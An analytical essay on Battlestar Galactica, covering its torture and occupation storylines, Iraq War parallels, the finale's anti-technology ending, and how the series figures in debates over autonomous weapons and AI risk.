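In "Pegasus", which aired in September 2005, Galactica meets the other surviving battlestar. Its commander, Admiral Helena Cain, outranks Adama and takes over the fleet. She has a Cylon prisoner, a copy of Number Six called Gina, who had served on her ship. Cain's crew have beaten and raped Gina. When Baltar goes to examine her, she is lying on the floor of her cell and won't speak.

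Photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, in Iraq, had come out the year before. Eick told the law professors that the writers didn't take stories from the headlines, but he thought Cain, "a war criminal, basically", captured something in American culture at the time. He was less interested in what the government had done than in what it could do, and whether anyone would set a limit.

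Moore was struck that Americans were debating torture at all. He said he wanted to put viewers in the room with it, make them uncomfortable and leave them unsure whose side they were on, without telling them the answer. He was pleased that both the conservative *National Review* and the liberal *Salon* liked the show.

The plots are less neutral than he suggests. When Starbuck tortures Leoben in the first season, there is no bomb to find. Cain's interrogators learn nothing from torturing Gina, but she eventually talks to Baltar, who has brought her food and spoken to her kindly. What she tells him helps the fleet destroy a resurrection ship. She then escapes and shoots Cain. Later she destroys a civilian ship with a nuclear warhead that Baltar gave her, and the Cylons find New Caprica by detecting the explosion. A viewer could still believe that torture is sometimes necessary, but these plots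 don't show it working.

The case for necessity is stronger in other episodes. In "33", Adama and Roslin order the destruction of a passenger ship with more than a thousand people aboard, because they think the Cylons are tracking it and it may be carrying nuclear weapons. Moore said he was interested in people who promise never to cross a certain line "until I've got to step over this line". Mary McDonnell, who played Roslin, wanted to show how a decent leader comes to cross it. In KUER's *At The U.N., 'Battlestar' Troops Talk Ethics Of War* (2009), she says that people who take unacceptable actions "are sometimes in positions where they don't see the solution". That describes Roslin well, though almost anyone who gave such an order would say the same afterwards.

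### New Caprica

Until the third season, American viewers could mostly see themselves in the humans. On 6 October 2006, with the Iraq War in its fourth year, the Sci Fi Channel showed "Occupation" and "Precipice" together. In these episodes, the Cylons have been running New Caprica for four months. They say they want to live in peace with the humans and teach them about God. They also run a prison, where they have gouged out one of Tigh's eyes, and recruit humans into a masked police force that arrests people at night.

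Tigh helps lead the resistance with Tyrol and Samuel Anders, and decides to use suicide bombers. The first is Duck, a former pilot whose wife the Cylons killed. He joins the police and blows himself up at their graduation ceremony. His target, Baltar, now a puppet president, has stayed away. In response, the Cylons round up about 200 people and decide to shoot them. Baltar refuses to sign the order until a Cylon holds a gun to his head.

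Maureen Ryan interviewed Moore about these episodes in 2006 and republished the interview on their twentieth anniversary. In Ryan (2026), *Battlestar Galactica Rewind*, he says that the writers knew about the parallels with Iraq and wanted to play the situation "as truthfully as we could". But he cared more about how the characters would react than about making a political argument. He thought that dramas about real events tend to get stuck in disputes over who said what, and that a story with spaceships let him avoid those disputes.

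In Moore's favourite scene, Baltar visits Roslin in her cell. Viewers expect to side with her because she is in prison and he is a collaborator, but then he asks whether she approves of suicide bombing. Moore says the question unsettles both her and the audience. It works because Baltar is right to ask it, even though he has less right to than almost anyone. Roslin has doubts herself, and when she later raises them with Tigh, he tells her he has a war to win.

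Neither of them mentions a flaw in Tigh's reasoning, which is that Cylons killed by a bomb come back to life, but the bomber and the human police standing nearby don't. In early drafts, the resistance kidnapped Cylons and kept them alive in a secret prison, so that their friends would wonder where they were. This would have been a cleverer way to fight people who can't be killed, though it also involved torture. Moore switched to suicide bombing because he thought it would be more powerful on screen. The bombs make some sense as a way to frighten collaborators, which makes Baltar's question harder for Roslin to answer.

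### Is it about Iraq?

Spencer Ackerman, reviewing the episodes for Slate in 2006, had no doubt that they alluded to Iraq. He pointed to the green night-vision footage of the raids, and to a Cylon who asks his colleagues how they had expected the humans to greet them, "With—oh, never mind." The unfinished line alludes to predictions by supporters of the invasion that Iraqis would welcome American troops with sweets and flowers. Ackerman took the series' message to Americans to be that an insurgency like Iraq's might have moral flaws but deserved support.

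A columnist at The American Conservative later called it "always absurd" to read the story that way, since all occupations and insurgencies have some features in common. That is too strong. Moore did have others in mind, including Vichy France, Vietnam and the West Bank. But when The A.V. Club suggested that Cavil nearly quotes Vice-President Dick Cheney, Moore agreed and said he was sometimes tempted to make a very specific connection to the news.

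The American Prospect's *Battlestar Galacticons* describes how Jonah Goldberg of *National Review*, a conservative fan, enjoyed the earlier seasons, in which peace activists were foolish and, he thought, the heroes were right to want to steal an election. By 2009 he was complaining of liberal propaganda. A historian at the USIH Blog (2015) still considered "Occupation" Hollywood's best wartime critique of the Iraq occupation.

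As a critique of the Iraq war, the New Caprica storyline depends on a weak comparison. The Cylons have already killed nearly the whole human race, billions of people, so the survivors would feel entitled to resist them even if they governed New Caprica gently. Americans had done nothing comparable to Iraqis, so even if the resistance on New Caprica is just, it doesn't follow that the Iraqi insurgency was. Ackerman objected that the show's insurgents were milder than the real ones. The New Capricans argue about whether they may kill collaborators, he wrote, while some Iraqi insurgents were taking power drills to their rivals' skulls.

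The story's more modest achievement is to get viewers who have only thought of suicide bombers as monsters to spend two hours with one whose reasons they understand. They may still decide he was wrong, as Roslin partly does.

Because of their religions, neither side simply stands for Islam or for America. Repphun (2011), in *'You Can't Hide from the Things that You've Done Anymore'*, reads the series as an allegory of how the West understands and misunderstands Islam, and argues that the series undermines the "clash of civilizations" theory that cultures and religions are bound to come into conflict. At first the Cylons look like jihadists, with their one God and their sleeper agents, but on New Caprica they look more like missionaries with an army. Their belief in a single God of love was also closer to what most American viewers believed than the Colonials' religion was.

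Andréolle calls the series "fundamentally anti-militaristic", which is hard to reconcile with how New Caprica ends. Galactica falls through the sky, launches its fighters and jumps away just before it hits the ground, in what may be the most exciting rescue in the series. The writers loved battleships even though they had doubts about what soldiers do. Nicholas Kiersey, who edited *Battlestar Galactica and International Relations* (2013) with Iver Neumann, allows for this mixture. He told WOUB, in *What "Battlestar Galactica" Can Teach Us About International Relations* (2013), that the contributors had asked whether the show was making the world better or worse, "and sometimes it's both". One chapter of the book describes how Egyptian protesters in Tahrir Square put quotations from the show on their placards.

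### The United Nations and the machines

On 17 March 2009, three days before the finale, Moore, Eick, Olmos and McDonnell joined a panel at the United Nations in New York. The UN wanted to interest film and television makers in humanitarian problems, according to UN News' *UN and Battlestar Galactica host discussion of human rights and armed conflict* (2009). About 500 people came, including a hundred high-school students. The organisers showed clips of Starbuck torturing Leoben and of what Cain's crew did to Gina, and UN officials talked about similar abuses around the world. Moore said he had found Tigh's defence of suicide bombing frightening to write because Tigh wasn't crazy. "People who do these things are human beings," he said, according to Gizmodo's *The Night Battlestar Galactica Took Over The U.N.* (2009). Olmos insisted in a speech that there is only one race, the human race,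 and got the whole chamber shouting the Colonial fleet's "So say we all!"

It was a strange thing to shout after watching those clips, because Leoben's and Gina's torturers tell themselves that their prisoners don't belong to the human race. The officials had no reason to dwell on that, since for them the Cylons stood for human prisoners, who obviously have rights. But this reading leaves out the question of whether a machine has rights. If a Cylon only stands for a foreigner, "it's only a machine" is a slur and simply wrong, but if a Cylon really is a machine, the claim might be right and needs an answer.

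Reading the Cylons as foreigners also creates a problem for the allegory. After 2001, many Americans suspected Muslim neighbours who had done nothing. The series clearly disapproves of that kind of suspicion, and the episode "Litmus" shows where it leads. Yet the suspicious people on Galactica are partly right, because there are Cylon agents aboard. Boomer's hidden program makes her dangerous even while she believes she is loyal, which was never true of any immigrant.

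Lamarche instead reads New Caprica as a picture of people losing control of their government to artificial intelligence. The Cylons are artificial intelligences, but this reading hardly fits how they behave there. They hold meetings, hire informers, draw up lists and shoot people, as human occupiers have done.

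## What does the finale warn about, and does the warning hold up?

The series ends with "Daybreak", a three-part story that finished airing on 20 March 2009. Cavil is holding Hera, Athena's half-human daughter, at the Cylons' home base beside a black hole, and Adama leads a volunteer crew to rescue her. They find her, but Cavil's soldiers reach Galactica's bridge and he seizes her again. Baltar persuades him to listen and says that God is a force of nature who takes no side, and that breaking the cycle of wars is "in our hands, and our hands only".

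The Final Five offer Cavil the secret of resurrection in return for the child and peace. Each of them knows only part of it, so they have to link their minds. Through the link, Tyrol learns that another of the Five, Tory Foster, killed his wife. He strangles her, and the secret is lost. The truce collapses, and Cavil shoots himself.

Galactica escapes because of Starbuck, who died in the third season and came back without knowing how. She turns the notes of the song "All Along the Watchtower" into coordinates, and the ship arrives near our own planet, about 150,000 years ago. The people already living there have no language. The survivors call the planet Earth, after the ruined one they found earlier.

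Adama's son Lee proposes that the survivors give up their technology and spread across the planet in small groups instead of building a city. He thinks their science has always advanced faster than their morals. They share out the remaining supplies, and Samuel Anders steers the empty ships into the sun. The Centurions, whose minds the other Cylons had once restricted, get a warship and their freedom.

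In the last scene, two figures who look like Baltar and Number Six walk through present-day Times Square. They serve some divine power and have appeared throughout the series as visions, one to Baltar and the other to Caprica Six. They read a news story about "mitochondrial Eve", the most recent woman from whom everyone alive descends through an unbroken line of mothers. She is Hera, so everyone alive today is part Cylon. The two figures compare the city with the worlds that fell before it and wonder whether it all has to happen again. The one who looks like Six thinks it might not, because a complex system that repeats itself often enough may eventually do something surprising. Then the song plays over footage of real robots.

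### What keeps repeating

The Colonials' scriptures teach that all this has happened before and will happen again. By the finale, viewers know it has happened on Kobol, on the first Earth and in the Twelve Colonies.

Moore explained the middle round, on the first Earth, after a press screening, in Alan Sepinwall's *Ronald D. Moore finale Q&A* (2009). He said the people there were Cylons who had started again on their own world and still had enough humanity in them that they "essentially destroyed themselves" in a war among Cylons. "No Exit" attributes the destruction to their mechanical servants, which is consistent with Moore's account if both sides count as Cylons.

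Lee blames the cycle on technology. Nobody could have built a Cylon without computers, so his plan to give it up prevents another war for a very long time. The earlier rounds were a few thousand years apart, and this gap lasts about 150,000. But the plan works only until somebody invents computers again, and by then nobody remembers why they might be dangerous.

The Cylons could also blame slavery, which they rebelled against. Freeing the Centurions addresses that grievance, and it is probably the wisest thing anyone does in the finale. It is also risky for the humans, since nothing prevents the Centurions from coming back. But it settles matters only with machines that already exist, and the people who build the next ones will never have heard of the Centurions.

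Moore's account of the first Earth points to a third cause, human nature. The people there were artificial themselves and should have known better, but they still built servants and ended up at war with them. The humanoid Cylons did much the same when they restricted the Centurions' minds. Neither of the survivors' decisions changes human nature. People without technology can do less damage, but they can still enslave each other or kill with their bare hands, as Tyrol does when he ends the peace talks by strangling Tory.

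Across the three rounds, slavery best explains why the wars start, and human nature best explains why nobody learns from them. Technology mostly determines how many people die. Yet the survivors use their one chance at a fresh start to get rid of technology, and they leave no record of what went wrong.

The plot may explain why the characters destroy their ships. Moore said the writers had decided a couple of years earlier that the fleet would reach our Earth in the past. Viewers had noticed that the Colonials wore modern suits and used modern slang, which made sense to him only if we had somehow inherited those things from them. Because nobody has ever found the remains of a battlestar, that ending required the ships to disappear, whether or not the characters had a good argument for destroying them.

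### Thirty-eight thousand people and no objections

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2009), called the social science of the finale's last half hour absurd. He had admired the series for showing that people quarrel even when only one course makes sense, and he recalls Tigh predicting riots in the first season because civilians couldn't take baths. Yet in the end everyone embraces what he calls Lee's "bizarre Luddite epiphany" and gives up nearly all their technology. Caplan acknowledges that Japan largely banned guns, but he thinks a society needs brutal central enforcement to give up a technology, and the fleet was a contentious democracy.

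He is right that somebody should have objected. A mother with a sick child might have wanted to keep the hospital. In the script, only Baltar's former lawyer, now the president, remarks on how willing people are, and he attributes it to a wish for a clean slate.

In the magazine Strange Horizons, Roz Kaveney called the idea of abandoning technology "staggeringly stupid", because it means giving up medicine for short, cold lives. Her fellow reviewer Karen Meisner also found the decision boneheaded, but thought it was exactly how these people would behave. They had spent years in decaying ships, eating algae under something close to military rule. A war for dominance had destroyed their worlds, so they chose to mix with the people they found instead of building another capital. Meisner doesn't take this as advice to viewers, who can see from the final scene in Times Square that it failed.

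That is a good defence of the characters, and it makes the ending sadder than it looks. It is harder to reconcile with the finale's sunlit grassland and swelling music, or with the fact that no one shows any regret.

Joseph Reagle, in *Sci-Fi Visions of Technology*, objects to what the survivors destroy. They are the last carriers of their civilisation, and they send all its art, music, philosophy and history into the sun with their ships. He thinks they could at least have used the ships' metal for ploughs and arrowheads. He doesn't see how any of this prevents slavery, despots or world war, because he thinks the problem is human rather than technical. He prefers the Ba'ku, a people in a *Star Trek* film who can repair an android's brain but choose to live as farmers and craftsmen. He admits that the film never explains how they learned such restraint, and some of their children got bored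 and left.

One of Caplan's readers similarly argued that the only way to break a cycle is to remember it, and would have left Galactica in orbit with copies of its logs. Another replied that the orbit would have decayed long before anyone could read them. The fleet could still have tried to leave some warning, but nobody in the finale suggests it. In Ryan's *See You On the Other Side* (2009), the interviewer relayed a similar doubt to Moore from the television critic James Poniewozik, who asked whether the fleet should have passed on its technology and kept its gods and philosophy to itself. Moore answered that this depended on what happened next, because the cycle "can still be broken".

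### Who is steering?

A divine power also complicates the warning by steering events. It brings Starbuck back from the dead, gives several characters the same vision of an opera house so that they will protect Hera, and hides the route to Earth in a song. Baltar tells Cavil that the future is in their own hands, but soon afterward Starbuck uses the song to enter the jump coordinates that take them to Earth.

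Robin Hanson, an economist who rewatched the whole series, thinks the power's record is terrible. In *BSG As Horror Tale*, he points out that the prophecies usually predict later prophecies correctly but are seldom useful. They lead the fleet to a dead planet. Humans and Cylons then spend their last resources fighting over a child who, in his view, hardly matters. The survivors get a pleasant green world, where he expects most to die because they don't know how to farm or forage. Since the power seems to have foreseen all this, it allowed the destruction and encouraged more of it. Hanson concludes that one can read the series as a horror story about people who never question the voices guiding them.

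This reading is odd but hard to refute from the plot. Hanson probably blames the power for too much, since Cavil wanted all the humans dead and the Cylons could have found reasons to keep chasing them without any prophecy. But the power did have the means to warn the Colonies about the attack, and its messenger worked on other things instead, such as improving Baltar's character.

Kaveney argues that science fiction promises that people can reason their way out of trouble, and that an ending brought about by God breaks that promise. She also thinks God's plan has failed on its own terms if all that effort to make us part Cylon ends with robots that signal our own apocalypse. Meisner, who enjoyed the mysticism more, was troubled by the suggestion that people can't save themselves without a miracle.

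Moore defended both the finale's religion and its hopeful ending. He told Ryan that a divine presence had been in the story since the miniseries, and that defining it would make it less interesting. He also saw fate and free will as ideas that people hold equally strongly and can't quite reconcile. He had always assumed that at least some of the characters would find a home. Olmos had kept pitching a bleaker ending, in which the fleet arrives at modern Earth to cheering crowds and the American president orders a nuclear strike. Moore told Sepinwall that he was never tempted, because the show "was never about saying that people are irredeemable".

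That answers the charge that he went soft at the end, but it does little to support the warning. The fleet survives its mistakes because something supernatural wants it to, and real people can't count on that.

### "The door we're about to go through"

Sepinwall asked Moore whether the finale contained any commentary on current events. Moore replied that it did only at the very end, with the robots. He said he had just seen a scientist predict true artificial intelligence within about five years, "or something crazy". Writers since *Frankenstein* had imagined people creating life that turns on them, he said, and now "we're right there". He thought people should think about it and "understand the door we're about to go through".

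This is a much milder warning than the one Lee acts on. Moore asks people to think before they build robots, but he doesn't tell them to stop building them or to throw away their computers.

The robots in the finale's closing footage were mostly curiosities that could walk, dance or smile. By late 2026, carmakers had been trying out humanoid robots in their factories. The Cylons also began as useful labour, but so did tractors, so the similarity alone doesn't suggest that a revolt will follow. A robot that can do factory work has the physical abilities the story requires, but a revolt also requires a mind that objects to the work. Factory trials provide no evidence either way about whether robots have such a mind.

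### Cylons and killer robots

News reports on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, referred to *Battlestar Galactica* and *The Terminator* as early as 2007, before the series ended, according to Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), by the political scientist Charli Carpenter. When delegates from 87 countries met in Geneva in May 2014 to discuss these weapons, a few reports carried pictures of Cylons.

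Critics accused the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban, of frightening the public with Hollywood images. Carpenter, who also wrote for the 2013 book on the series and international relations, thinks they had it backwards. Humanitarian groups at first turned the issue down because it sounded like science fiction, and they launched the campaign only in 2013. They then adopted the press's nickname, partly to get the joke out of the way, and argued from the laws of war. In Geneva it was supporters of the weapons who brought up films, to dismiss their opponents. Carpenter's *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016) draws on interviews with leading campaigners and observation of their events.

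Both sides assumed that such images affect what people think. Kevin Young and Carpenter tested this in a survey experiment published in 2018, which they summarised for Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and franchises, several of them about killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half afterwards. If thinking about films makes people more afraid of the weapons, those asked about films first should have been more opposed to them.

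Overall, answering questions about films first didn't make people more opposed to autonomous weapons, and calling the weapons "killer robots" made no significant difference either. Only the most devoted viewers of science fiction were more opposed than others, and more so if they had answered the film questions first. A national survey in 2013 had also found no effect from asking about films first.

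The order of the questions was random, so the study gives fairly good evidence that a brief reminder of robot films doesn't change most people's minds. It provides weaker evidence about the effect of watching them for years. Devoted viewers chose to watch those films, and whatever drew them to science fiction might also make them wary of armed robots. Other surveys have linked watching science fiction with greater support for artificial intelligence, so even the direction of any influence isn't settled. In *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, Bode and colleagues (2024) still thought researchers knew relatively little about whether such stories shape public opinion.

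Researchers have more recently looked for other explanations. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, in January 2026. They asked about six military uses of AI, which differed in whether the system helped to kill and how autonomous it was. Fully autonomous killing had the least support in every country, but people didn't reject military AI in general. The best predictor of support was a belief that AI is beneficial, followed by a hawkish view of foreign policy. The researchers suggest that experience with everyday technology, such as smart toasters, may matter more than fear of killer robots.

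Jungherr and colleagues also found that people who saw more risk in AI were more willing to support its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suggest that some people may see a dangerous technology as one their own side needs. The survey had no questions about films, but this result gives some reason to doubt that frightening stories can slow an arms race.

### "We did warn against AI"

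The cast have become more certain about the message over time. Some twenty years after the miniseries, Tricia Helfer, who played Number Six, told Fox News that "we did warn against AI while we were shooting it". She thought humanoid Cylons were still a little way off, but she accepted that AI was here to stay and wanted it regulated. Olmos was blunter at a fan convention in 2025. He said, with some exaggeration, that Musk was making "1 billion toasters right as we speak", and that robots would soon be washing windows, picking crops and minding children (McMillan, 2025, *Battlestar Galactica's Cylons are being created now by Elon Musk says Adama*). He added that Moore had told him a few months earlier it was sad that his reality had come true.

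When the series arrived on Paramount+ in May 2026, Salon's *"Battlestar Galactica" had Cylons — We have AI* (2026) compared the hidden Cylons with AI-generated images that people can't tell from real ones. It also took the survival of Adama's un-networked ship as a lesson in relying on people more than on circuitry.

Helfer's warning is about regulation, Olmos's is about household robots, and Salon's is about fakes and dependence. All three worries are reasonable, but the series can illustrate any of them, which is a reason to doubt that it predicted one in particular. None of the three mentions the Cylons' complaint that people enslaved them. Sam Esmail, who was developing a new version before the streaming service Peacock dropped it, told an interviewer in 2023 that robots becoming our overlords was a "very facile" way to see the problem.

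Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity, objects to using stories as evidence about AI. His 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* discusses films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, but not this series. He argues that writers choose events to suit the story, so an event's appearance in fiction is no evidence of how likely it is. Even people who know a film is fiction, he says, start from it and adjust their expectations too little. They end up debating whether the robots will hate us instead of asking what a real system would do.

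The objection applies well to the cycle. The same group of writers wrote the destruction of all three civilisations, and they worked out much of the first Earth's history only in the last season. Three real collapses would give a historian good reason to worry about the fourth civilisation, but three invented ones don't. The objection mostly doesn't apply to Moore's advice to Sepinwall, since people can have good reason to think before they build a mind even though Cylons are fictional.
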